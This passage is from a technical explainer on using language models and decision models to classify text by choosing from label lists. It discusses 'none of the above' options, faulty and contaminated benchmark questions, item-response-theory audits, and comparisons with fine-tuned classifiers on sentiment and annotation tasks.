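A classifier can reject a text when the probability of its top label falls below a threshold. This works only if confidence drops when the right label is absent, and often it doesn't drop much. Munot gave Jev and Liquid d1 lists with no correct option, and their average top probability was still between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and task. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that six models answering questions about videos were nearly as confident without the right answer in the list as with it. In most cases, they gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero.

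The softmax is part of the reason, because it only compares the options with one another. A bad label can get a high probability if it fits slightly better than the other bad labels. Scores of −8 and −10 give the same probabilities as scores of 2 and 0.

The prompt can also describe the out-of-scope case. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), the prompt lists the intents and defines an additional out-of-scope label, so a language model can return that label directly. The fine-tuned classifiers in the same experiments needed an extra step to detect out-of-scope messages. The two can also be combined, so that a classifier that needs little compute handles the clear cases and a language model handles the uncertain ones. However, if the classifier gives an out-of-scope message the wrong label with high confidence, the message never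 reaches the language model.

### Does an "other" label solve the problem?

Adding "other" or "none" gives every text a correct option and lets decision models like Jev reject the rest of the list. But the model still has to choose the new label when it applies. In the experiments with "none of the above", many models chose it too rarely and some chose it too often.

Training can make a model better at recognizing when none of the listed answers is right, but worse at finding the right answer when it is listed. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with "none of the above" as an option, using pairs of good and bad answers. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. On questions without the option, accuracy stayed at about 63%.

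The effect of an "other" label on a real task depends on how many texts are out of scope. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages fit none of a company's labels, and a model labels the remaining 950 correctly. Without an "other" label, it makes 50 mistakes. Suppose adding the label lets it recognise 30 of the 50, but it also puts 4% of the ordinary messages, or 38, under "other". It now makes 20 + 38 = 58 mistakes, so its accuracy is lower. The company may still prefer this result if a person reads everything under "other", because only 20 messages go to the wrong department unnoticed instead of 50.

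The wording of the label also matters. "None of the above" has a meaning only in relation to the rest of the list, so a model that scores each option without seeing the others, as UniMC and Kev-4B do, can't determine whether it is true. A description with its own content, such as "about delivery, price or anything else besides the machine's parts", gives such a model something to compare with the text. The exact phrase can affect the result even when a model sees the whole list. GPT-3.5 found the right answer to 32.3% of the mathematics problems when Song and colleagues wrote "None of the above", and to 16.7% when they wrote "Something else".

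A caller can also ask for the best label first and then ask a separate yes/no question about whether that label applies. The ordinary question is more accurate for comparing labels, and the answer to the yes/no question doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The caller shouldn't assume that 0.5 is the right threshold for "yes", though. When Munot asked about the two tennis passages separately, Jev gave them only 0.31 and 0.14, although both were necessary. A suitable threshold has to be set using labelled examples, including texts that fit none of the labels.

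## How much do faulty and memorised questions distort the score?

Most of the results so far rely on the answer key being correct and the questions being new to the model, but neither is always true. Unlike elimination and letter bias, which come with the multiple-choice format, a wrong key is an error in a particular dataset and can be corrected without giving up the format.

Four such faults matter most. First, the answer key may be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found an item on Japanese business etiquette whose keyed answer is that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Second, an item may have more than one defensible answer. One MMLU-Pro question asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and its options include both "zero" (the keyed answer) and "does not change". Third, the distractors may be so badly written that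 nobody would choose them, like the HellaSwag ending that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Fourth, the model may have seen the question and its answer in training, which researchers call contamination.

### What a wrong key does to the score

Suppose 5 of every 100 questions have a wrong key. A model that knows every answer chooses the right option on those five, loses all five points and scores 95%. For other models,

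measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + m × e

where e is the share of wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on the correctly keyed questions, and m is how often it picks the wrongly keyed option.

The last term can change a ranking. If e is 5%, a model with an a of 96% that never agrees with a wrong key scores 91.2%. A model with an a of 94% scores 91.8% if it agrees with half of the wrong keys, perhaps because it has memorised them or makes the same mistakes as the question writers.

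### An audit of twelve benchmarks

The 2026 toolkit *BenchMarker* uses language models as judges to check for faults that teachers try to avoid in exams. To detect contamination, it searches the web for each question with its keyed answer, and a judge checks whether the item itself appears there, not just the fact it tests. To detect shortcuts, it shows three models only the options and has them choose an answer and guess the missing question. It flags a shortcut if they choose correctly but guess a different question. Judges also check each item against 19 writing rules from education, such as having exactly one right answer.

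One question reads "The appropriate place to put this item is a recycling bin", and the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. It has a shortcut, because the can is the only drink, and a grammatical fault, because the singular "this item" doesn't fit "plates".

The toolkit's developers checked the judges against 8,042 human labels. About half came from an earlier study of university exams. One researcher labelled the rest, and a second, who labelled a sample of them, agreed with the first more than 80% of the time. The best judges agreed with the human labels with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.61 for shortcuts, 0.53 for writing faults and 0.44 for contamination.

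The best single judge matched 82% of the human labels for writing faults in benchmarks, but a program that labelled every item faultless would have matched 74%. When the contamination check flagged an item, it was right 86% of the time, but it missed many items that people could find online. The toolkit is therefore better suited to comparing benchmarks than to deciding whether a single question is sound.

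The audit covered up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark. These six show the range:

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Found online | Two or more writing faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | Student exams | 24% | 25% |
| MMLU | Student exams | 45% | 64% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts working with a language model | 6% | 77% |
| Social IQa | Paid online workers | Under 1% | 95% |
| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's authors | 47% | 97% |
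| HellaSwag | Existing texts, with machine-written distractors | Under 1% | 100% |

Exam questions had fewer writing faults but were often online, partly because flashcard and tutoring sites copy them. Shortcuts affected between 4% and 23% of items across the twelve benchmarks.

Educators consider a question with two or more writing faults unacceptable, but it may still be answerable. The most common fault outside student exams was failing to state the problem directly in the question. HellaSwag probably has this fault by design, since it asks for the continuation of a text. Implausible distractors are a more serious problem, and they affected 56% of the questions that didn't come from student exams.

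The developers then gave the questions to ten models:

| Fault | Accuracy on flagged items | Accuracy on other items | Ranking without flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found online | 81% | 76% | Unchanged |
| Shortcut | 77% | 77% | Unchanged |
| Two or more writing faults | 75% | 83% | Shifts of up to two places |

The contamination result is weaker than the averages suggest. Models did better on the items found online in only four of the twelve benchmarks, and two of those four had hardly any such items. The difference was clear in MMLU, where models scored 85% on the items found online and 75% on the others, but the questions that study sites copy may be easier to begin with. The result for writing faults is more consistent. Accuracy was lower on the faulty items in all eleven benchmarks that allowed a comparison, although those items could be harder for other reasons.

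When the developers removed the items with writing faults, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the ranking less. The top three models had been within 1.3 points of one another, so the faults changed the order of closely matched models but did not make a weak model look strong.

### Commonsense questions with several good answers

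Questions about everyday life often have no single right answer. In one Social IQa item, Ash has redeemed themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and the reader must say whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. For *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024), people rated each answer separately from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). "Proud" had the highest average rating, at 4.8, followed by "relieved" at 4.2 and "accomplished" at 3.6, but "proud" is not the answer marked correct in the dataset.

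Palta and colleagues collected ratings for 250 questions from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. In 22.4% of them, the keyed answer didn't have the highest average rating. A mismatch doesn't prove the key wrong, because each average came from only five people, and when others saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the key more than 87% of the time. But when the researchers read the mismatched questions, they found an evident problem in nearly all of them, most often ambiguity or an option that didn't fit the question.

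On Social IQa, GPT-4 chose the keyed answer on 53.8% of the mismatched questions and 89.9% of the rest. Its overall score was 81.7%, so the mismatched questions lowered it by about 8 points. People's accuracy also fell on these questions, from 94.4% to 71.2%.

Faults in HellaSwag can push a score in opposite directions. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine all 10,042 questions in the public validation set and compared a sample of its judgments with people's. Gemini found implausible distractors, which can raise a score, in 85.1% of the questions. It also found several correct options in 8.0% and a wrong key in 1.1%, both of which can lower a score. The estimates depend on the judge, since *BenchMarker* puts the share with several correct options at 18%.

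The small model Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% overall. It scored 54% on questions with language errors in the correct option and 65% on those with errors in a distractor. Faults can therefore partly cancel out in the total, leaving a score that looks reasonable but depends on the quality of the writing as well as on common sense. The model was also right more often when the correct ending was the longest (72%) than when it wasn't (59%).

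### Wrong labels in classification

Classification avoids most faults in distractors because the options are the labels themselves. Wrong keys remain a problem. With two labels, a model that misjudges a text with a wrong label gets credit for it, so if the model's errors are unrelated to the annotators',

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

With 5% of the labels wrong, a model that is right about 90% of the texts scores 86%.

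*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets for such errors. The datasets label whether one text is factually consistent with another. In one example, the source text called Hillary Clinton the 2016 Democratic presidential nominee, but the dataset labelled "She is the nominee in 2016" inconsistent.

Four language models, each given four prompts, relabelled 160 examples from each dataset. Where their combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreement. They found errors in 6.2% of the labels for paraphrases, 8.1% for fact verification, 16.9% for summaries and 21.2% for dialogue. With 21.2% of labels wrong, the formula gives a model with 90% true accuracy a score of 73%.

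The corrections changed the ranking of the nine models that Nahum and colleagues compared. They ranked them by how well their scores separated consistent from inconsistent examples (AUC):

| Model | AUC, original labels | AUC, corrected labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd to 1st |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | Stayed 4th |
| DeBERTa, trained first on language inference | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st to 2nd |
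| DeBERTa, without that training | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd to 8th |

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Both DeBERTa models were classifiers fine-tuned on other examples from the same datasets, so they may have learned some of the annotators' errors.

The method somewhat favours the language models. The researchers checked only labels that conflicted with the models' labels, so errors that the models shared with the annotators stayed in the answer key. GPT-4 was also one of the four models that relabelled the data. GPT-4o was not, but its accuracy still rose from 74% to 83%, so some label errors had clearly made the language models look worse than they were.

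### How tests for memorisation work

Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. One method is to reword the questions. If a model has memorised only the published wording, its accuracy should fall.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and on reworded versions of them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% when the questions described people or things indirectly instead of naming them. But GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the originals, which is so low for a strong model that the software may have misread its answers.

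Rewording can also change a score for reasons unrelated to memory. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases where a model failed the original question but answered a paraphrase correctly, which memorisation can't explain. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the distractors lowered the accuracy of three small models on easy science questions by about 12 to 13%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on six reworded benchmarks and found that scores changed but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Older benchmarks, which models have had more chance to memorise, tended to show more losses, but the trend was not statistically significant.

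Another method replaces the keyed answer with "none of the above" to test whether a model only remembers the answer's text or can work out the answer and notice that it is missing. Chizhov and colleagues include this test in BenCheck, their software for auditing benchmarks. On HellaSwag, Gemma 3 12B switched to "none of the above" on only 6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

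This is weak evidence of memorisation, because many models avoid "none of the above" and another ending may be acceptable. In Kim and Jung's mathematics experiment, GPT-5 seldom chose a wrong option after the right one was removed, which would be unlikely if it had only memorised the answer key.

Testers can also hide part of an item and ask the model to restore it. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option from each of 513 MMLU questions. The models reproduced its exact text 14.2% of the time on average, and Qwen3-235B 21.4% of the time. Their much higher figure of 72.5% includes cases where a model restored half the words of an option or one missing word of a question, which a good reader can often do without having seen the item. For example, if three options are "only the first", "only the second" and "both", the fourth is probably "neither".

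In the medical tests in *From Small to Large*, the strongest models could reconstruct some questions when shown only the answer options. Their accuracy didn't fall much on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorised questions don't seem to account for most of their score. However, a model may remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question.

### Finding wrong keys with item statistics

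Wrong keys provide another test for memorisation, since a model that agrees with them unusually often may have seen them in training. Finding them by hand is slow, so Land and Bikel used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker together with the properties of each question. In their version, the probability that a model chooses the keyed answer is

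P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As ability increases, P moves from c to d.

With a correct key, d is normally close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models choose the keyed answer less often, and a d of 0 fits the results better. On a question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a strong model with an ability of 2 would choose the keyed answer 91% of the time if d is 1, but 3% of the time if d is 0.

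Land and Bikel ranked about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks by how much better the second curve fitted the results of 114 models. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no clear best answer, GPT-5.4 classified 95% as having a wrong key. It did so after comparing several strong models' assessments, so the figure could include mistakes that strong models share. A correctly keyed question can also produce the same pattern if weak models guess and strong ones all choose a plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore recommend that people review the flagged questions before changing any key.

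They also found possible contamination in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, which scores other models' answers for use in training. On benchmarks that test which of several answers is better, it agreed with 78% of the suspicious answer keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on the benchmark data or tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but its answers alone can't show which.

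### Learning from wrong answers

Ordinary scoring treats all wrong answers alike. In one science question, the right answer is the Sun, and models with partial knowledge tend to choose Saturn. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, use such patterns with a nominal response model, which gives every option its own curve:

P(option k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / (sum of the same expression over all options)

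Here c_k is how attractive the option is to a model of average ability, and a_k is how that attractiveness changes as ability θ rises. Fei and colleagues added terms for each model's confidence, its preference for certain positions and how it guesses on hard questions.

The statistical model was fitted to the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 questions. Knowing which wrong option a language model chose doubled the statistical information that an average question provides about its ability. For 48 of the language models, the estimated abilities had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a public ranking based on people's preferences between written answers, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy. As few as 41 well-chosen questions reproduced the ranking from the full set with a Kendall's tau of 0.85, meaning about 7 or 8% of the pairs of models changed order. A test that short can separate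 most models but is unreliable for models of similar ability.

The method needs each option's probability, which some companies don't disclose, and it assumes that a single ability explains performance on every subject. It also doesn't identify that ability, so if skill at eliminating options helps on all the questions, the estimate includes that skill.

### Repairing the questions

Rules for writing questions can prevent some faults before anyone collects answers. Balepur and colleagues recommend that writers follow educators' guidelines by keeping the options similar in length and basing distractors on common student mistakes. Applying such rules to an existing benchmark is harder, because fixing one fault often creates another.

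*BenchMarker* reports that the share of questions with several correct answers fell from 18% in HellaSwag to 4% in GoldenSwag, its revised subset, but the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%. MMLU-Pro's extra machine-written distractors made the test harder partly because they raised the share of questions with more than one correct option from 10% to 22%. When GPT-5.2 was asked to rewrite TruthfulQA questions using a list of their faults, the share with two or more faults fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the questions gained a new fault.

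Deleting faulty questions is simpler, but it can change what a benchmark covers. HellaSwag takes its texts from video descriptions and how-to guides. Chizhov and colleagues warn that strict filtering would remove most of the video descriptions and leave a test mainly about following instructions.

Correcting an answer key or a sentence also can't give a subjective question a single right answer. For the question about Ash, a tester could accept several answers or compare the model's probabilities with people's ratings. New questions reduce contamination only until they appear online, so a public benchmark needs regular new questions or a private set. Even if every question were flawless, a model could work backwards from the options.

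## How well does answering from options work on real sentiment and classification tasks?

The most direct test is to take tasks for which researchers have already built a classifier and have a model answer the same items by choosing from the list of labels. Šuppa and Kopčan did this with 24 papers. They screened 18,201 papers from four language technology conferences, published between January 2024 and September 2026, and chose the 24 before seeing any model output. They picked 15 of them as likely hard cases, so the success rate applies only to this sample.

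### Replacing the classifiers of 24 papers

Each evaluation used the typed decision model Jev in place of the paper's predictor. It kept the paper's test items, label definitions and scoring rule, and took the question wording from the paper's prompt or annotation guidelines. Jev received no labelled examples. Of the 24 papers, 23 supplied a total of 46 comparable test sets, all in English, and one had none.

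Jev scored higher than the paper's method, or at most half a point lower, on 12 of the 46 test sets. On another 17, it scored lower than the paper's method but generally did about as well as an ordinary prompted language model. On the remaining 17, it fell further behind. After allowing for sampling error, Jev was clearly better than the paper's method on 8 test sets and clearly worse on 30, with no clear difference on the other 8.

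Many of the scores are F1 scores. For a single label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the texts deserving the label that the model finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. These seven test sets show the range of results:

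| Task | Labels | Measure | Jev | Prompted language model | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a scientific abstract | 53 | Accuracy | 79.0 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| Whether a chatbot refused a request | 3 | Accuracy | 87.0 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Whether life advice is safe | 2 | Macro-F1 | 78.4 | 74.4 | 96.5 |
| What a user wants from a virtual assistant | 76 | Macro-F1 | 86.0 | 83.7 | 95.7 |
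| Stance of a tweet towards a target | 3 | Macro-F1 | 60.7 | 49.9 | 81.2 |
| Kind of implicit hate in a post | 6 | Macro-F1 | 41.9 | 58.0 | 60.0 |
| Faults and injuries in a medical-device report | 1,154 | Macro-F1 | 32.9 | 43.0 | 54.0 |

Jev replaced the original method on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with more than 300. The number of labels may not be the only reason, because the original methods also differed. In all five two-label successes, the original method had not been trained on the task's human labels, and four of the five came from a single paper on checking whether a language model's answers are true. On the sixth two-label set, the life advice, the original method had been trained on such labels and beat Jev by 18 points. Across all 46 test sets, Jev replaced all 8 of the methods without this training and only 4 of the 38 with it. Two of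 those four used only a few labelled examples.

The number of possible answers probably matters as well. Jev's median score was 87% of the paper's score when there were at most ten and 61% when there were a hundred or more. Yet it did very well with 53 scientific topics, whose names are mostly self-explanatory, and badly at ranking 737 techniques for attacking computer systems when given only their names and descriptions.

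A shortlist makes a long list of labels manageable, but it limits a model's score when it leaves out correct labels. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, used a search program to pick 32 of 100 subject labels for each European legal document. The shortlists included only 31.2% of the correct labels. Even a model that chose perfectly from them would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.312, giving an F1 of 2 × 0.312 / 1.312, or about 0.48.

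Jev's rivals had similar strengths and weaknesses. Šuppa and Kopčan sent the same questions to three of them on 45 of the test sets, leaving out one because of its cost. The median difference from Jev's score was −0.5 points for Cloudflare's Clef, −0.4 for Microsoft-Decision-1 and −2.0 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Each rival's result fell in the same one of the three groups as Jev's on at least 37 of the 45 test sets, so the failures they share can't be due only to a peculiarity of Jev.

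### Labels that mean more than their names

Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan blamed unstated annotation conventions for 18 of them. One such convention was to label posts that promote hate groups as "Incitement to Violence". Annotators gave this label to 150 posts and Jev gave it to 85, so Jev found at most 57% of the 150. A careful person might do no better if they saw only the label's name.

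Catch-all labels often depend on coding rules. In *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had language models sort Germans' reasons for taking part in a survey into 22 categories. The human coders put "don't know" and fillers such as "???" under "no reason". GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, left more than 60% of these answers uncategorised, apparently treating them as missing. Its macro-F1 was 0.71 with one example per category and 0.87 after fine-tuning on 4,048 coded answers. Much of the gain came from catch-all categories such as this one.

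The same label can also have different rules in different datasets. He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, had models judge from patient records whether a patient met a condition, with "insufficient information" as an option. Annotators for one dataset could draw some conclusions from what a record left out, while other datasets had their own default rules. On one set of hospital notes, Jev recognised 56.3% of the 142 conditions that the notes left open, and Qwen Flash recognised 9.9%, although both received the same definitions. On the other two datasets, the models had almost equal overall scores when they judged all the conditions for a patient together.

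In Šuppa and Kopčan's test, stating the missing conventions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average. When they took improved versions of the questions and removed the 65 sentences that stated a convention, scores fell by 1.3 points. This drop was not statistically significant or clearly different from the effect of removing the same amount of other text.

The effect of adding the sentences varied greatly between tasks. On the stance of tweets, two sets of sentences raised the score from 60.7 to more than 69, but a third raised it only to 61.8. On implicit hate, the clearest example of a hidden convention, one set raised the score from 41.9 to 44.0 and another raised it to 42.5. A language model had inferred the sentences from examples, so they may have missed the rules that mattered most. Some conventions may also be easier to learn from cases than to follow from a description.

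A task about news events supports the second possibility. The model has to say which of two events came first, and one label is "vague". Annotators had to choose a definite order if they were 80% confident of what the writer meant. Jev scored 54.4 with the original question, which included this rule. Jev scored 62.4 with a later version that omitted the rule but used labelled examples to adjust its answers.

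### What 500 labelled examples add

To measure the value of such examples, Šuppa and Kopčan gave several systems 500 of them on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short. Instead of retraining Jev, they had a second language model review its worst errors and rewrite the question over several rounds. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to convert Jev's probabilities into the dataset's labels. This method can work even when Jev answers the question incorrectly, as long as its answers differ consistently between texts with different labels.

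The results are easiest to compare as the share of the original gap that each method closed:

gap closed = (new score − prompt-only score) / (paper's score − prompt-only score)

On the life advice, Jev rose from 78.4 to 93.1, and the paper's method had scored 96.5. The share is therefore 14.7 / 18.1, or 81%. Over the 13 tasks, the medians were:

| Method | Gap closed | Tasks on which it reached the paper's score |
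|---|---|---|
| Jev, adjusted for how often each label occurs | 23% | 0 |
| Jev, with rewritten questions and logistic regression | 72% | 3 |
| A small encoder, fine-tuned | 59% | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, fine-tuned | 97% | 6 |

The figure of 500 understates the labelling required, because every method except the first also used between 376 and 1,000 more labelled texts to choose its final version. Šuppa and Kopčan also developed the rewriting procedure on eight of these tasks, including their test items, which could have inflated its results. But the median was again 72% on five tasks they added after finishing the procedure. The fine-tuned Qwen model had only one run per task.

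The rewritten questions also helped the other models, even though the search had optimised them for Jev. They closed 77% of Clef's own gap, 74% of Microsoft-Decision-1's and 43% of Luna's. They also closed 65% of the gap for the ordinary Qwen3.8-27B, whose choices were read from the option probabilities. It scored a median of 1.7 points below Clef, which Cloudflare had built from it. This agrees with the earlier comparisons in which the special interface gave no clear advantage in accuracy.

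### Fine-tuned classifiers in social science

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* compares zero-shot models with fine-tuned classifiers more broadly. Ibrahim and Zaki gave 18 labelling tasks to Jev, two small decision models and 19 language models. For 17 of the tasks, earlier researchers had published the score of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The best zero-shot model of 2026 scored lower than RoBERTa-large on 9 of those 17 tasks.

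The gaps between fine-tuned and zero-shot models were large in both directions. For recognising empathy in conversations between people supporting one another, the fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 71.6 and the best zero-shot model had 31.4. On one stance task, the zero-shot model scored 75.8 and the fine-tuned model scored 36.1. The need for a fine-tuned classifier therefore varies greatly by task and may not be clear from the task's description. Šuppa and Kopčan couldn't tell in advance which labels would be plain enough for prompting to work.

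Jev trailed the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks in the main comparison, by a median of 11.6 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Jev, because Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best of 19 models for each task using the same test items. The best model cost a median of 44 times as much. The number of options did not clearly predict how far Jev fell behind.

A trained classifier's lead can come from learning patterns in the dataset that are useless elsewhere, rather than from reading texts better. For example, Larson and Leach (2026) found in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that about 35% of the test pages in a popular set of scanned documents had a near-duplicate in the training data. A company whose texts come from another source may therefore gain less from fine-tuning than the benchmark suggests. But if it fine-tunes on its own texts, learning its annotators' conventions is a benefit.

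### Sentiment analysis is several tasks

*Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) divides sentiment analysis into 13 tasks with 26 datasets. Some of these tasks fit multiple choice much better than others.

Answering from options works best for labelling text as positive or negative, which models have done well for years. In 2022, the small UniMC model reached 91.6% accuracy on film reviews with these two labels, without examples. These tests normally leave out neutral sentences, so they don't measure whether a model can tell if a text contains an opinion.

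*EMO-JEV* (Zhang and Yu, 2026) tested harder versions on Jev and five language models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Each language model answered both directly and after written reasoning, and the last column gives the best of these ten results. All scores are macro-F1.

| Task | Labels | Jev | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets, with a neutral class | 3 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
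| Film reviews, from very negative to very positive | 5 | 52.4 | 55.6 |
| Emotions in tweets, any number of which may apply | 11 | 52.5 | 52.6 |
| Main emotion in Chinese texts | 7 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 2 | 83.6 | 87.0 |
| Humour in short texts | 2 | 92.9 | 96.6 |

Jev was close to the best model on most of these tasks, but all the models scored much lower on tasks with neutral classes, grades or emotions than on two-label reviews. The neutral class isn't the only possible reason for the lower score on tweets, because tweets differ from film reviews in other ways. Asking the models to reason before answering raised 17 of the 40 scores and lowered 23.

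A neutral class requires a decision about where opinion begins. "The machine arrived on Tuesday" is clearly neutral, but "It does what a washing machine should do" could be neutral or mildly positive. Zhang and Yu tried to make this decision explicit by asking Jev two questions. If u is the probability that the text contains an opinion, and b is the probability that the opinion is positive if there is one, then

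P(neutral) = 1 − u, P(positive) = u × b, P(negative) = u × (1 − b)

With u = 0.6 and b = 0.7, the results are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18, so the answer is narrowly "positive". This method scored 65.0 on the tweets, compared with 68.5 for a single question with three options. A version with extra questions about intensity scored 45.8 on the five grades, compared with 52.4. Each step in a split decision can introduce an error, and Jev was apparently better at weighing the labels together.

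Graded sentiment is difficult even for trained models. The best language model labelled 60.1% of the film reviews correctly, and Jev labelled 56.2%. The trained model in Liu and colleagues' experiments on this collection had scored 59.9%. Part of the difficulty probably lies in the labels, because only three people rated each phrase, and three others might have graded a borderline sentence differently.

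Several of the 11 emotions can apply at once, so Zhang and Yu asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each. Jev's macro-F1 was 52.5 but its accuracy was 11.4%, presumably because an answer counted as accurate only if all 11 decisions were right.

Asking about all the emotions in one prompt can cause a strong order bias. Kumar tried this with diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On texts labelled with emotions, the model answered "yes" for the alphabetically first label 99.4% of the time. Asking about each emotion separately removes this effect. Kumar used 200 labelled examples to set the threshold for "yes" and select the wording.

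Aspect-level sentiment is opinion about particular aspects of a product. "Wonderfully quiet, but the door leaked after a week" is positive about the noise and negative about the door, so a single label for the whole comment would lose that distinction. If a manufacturer knows in advance which aspects matter, it can ask one question about each, with the options "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "not mentioned". With four aspects, each comment has 4⁴, or 256, possible results.

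No list of options is enough if the model has to find the aspects itself, because customers may mention one that the manufacturer never thought of. The model must then output a set of pairs such as "door: negative", taking the first part from the text. Ibrahim and Zaki excluded two tasks from their comparison because the answers did not come from a fixed list, so a high average on tests like theirs is not evidence that a model can do such extraction.

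Decision models can still be part of an aspect-level system. Šuppa and Kopčan mention a 2026 competition entry that combines Jev's answers using 488 fitted coefficients. Such a system relies on labelled data and calculation as well as on choosing options.

### When annotators disagree

Even trained people often disagree about sentiment. Three experts labelled the same 945 tweets about US Supreme Court decisions as positive, neutral or negative. Their agreement was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they reviewed the tweets they had labelled differently.

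When each text has only one keyed answer, a model's score doesn't show how many texts people disagree on. Suppose everyone agrees on 70 of 100 texts, and people split 60 to 40 on each of the other 30. A model that always picks the majority's answer will score 70 + 30 × 0.6 = 88% on average if the key contains one randomly chosen person's label for each text, and 100% if it contains the majority's label.

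Accuracy against the key also doesn't distinguish a model that gives the majority's label a probability of 0.6 on these texts from one that gives it 0.99. Both get full marks, but only the first model's probabilities reflect how people judge the texts. Measured against the majority's labels, that model even appears underconfident, because it is always right but gives its answers a probability of only 0.6.

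Scoring models against the average expert rating preserves the experts' disagreement. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, did this with the Supreme Court tweets. They counted positive as 1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1, so a tweet that two experts called negative and one called neutral has a rating of about −0.67. They gave the models six examples and calculated each model's rating as the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". The correlations with the experts' averages were 0.740 for Jev, 0.816 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.841 for Qwen3.8-27B. A version of RoBERTa trained to classify sentiment on Twitter reached 0.659, so training on similar texts doesn't guarantee a better result.

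Researchers sometimes remove disputed texts instead. Denney and DiGiuseppe also tested whether models could tell if a tweet was about content moderation, using only tweets on which two trained assistants had agreed. This excluded 6.1% of the tweets from 2021 and 14.4% of those from 2023. Jev correctly labelled 89.0% of the remaining 2021 tweets and 76.2% of the remaining 2023 tweets. These figures don't cover the disputed tweets, which anyone applying Jev to all tweets would also have to label.

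### Rare labels

A test with equal numbers of each label can mislead people about how a classifier will perform in use. Suppose a manufacturer wants to find comments that report a fire risk, and 2% of its comments do. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of these comments that the model finds. Specificity is the share of the other comments that it does not flag. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 90%.

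Out of 10,000 comments, 200 report a fire risk and the model finds 180 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 9,800, which is 980 comments. Its precision is therefore 180 / (180 + 980), or about 16%. In general, if π is the share of texts that deserve the label,

precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

On a test where half the comments report a fire risk, the same model would have a precision of 90%. To reach even 50% on the real comments, it would need a specificity of about 98.2%. A precision of 16% may be good enough if people read the 1,160 flagged comments to find 180 dangerous machines, but not if every alarm automatically triggers a recall.

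In one of its 12 successes in the 24-paper experiment, Jev decided whether summaries of stories were faithful with a balanced accuracy of 77.4, against 65.7 for the original method. This is good evidence that Jev is better at separating faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, but its precision would depend on how common unfaithful summaries are.

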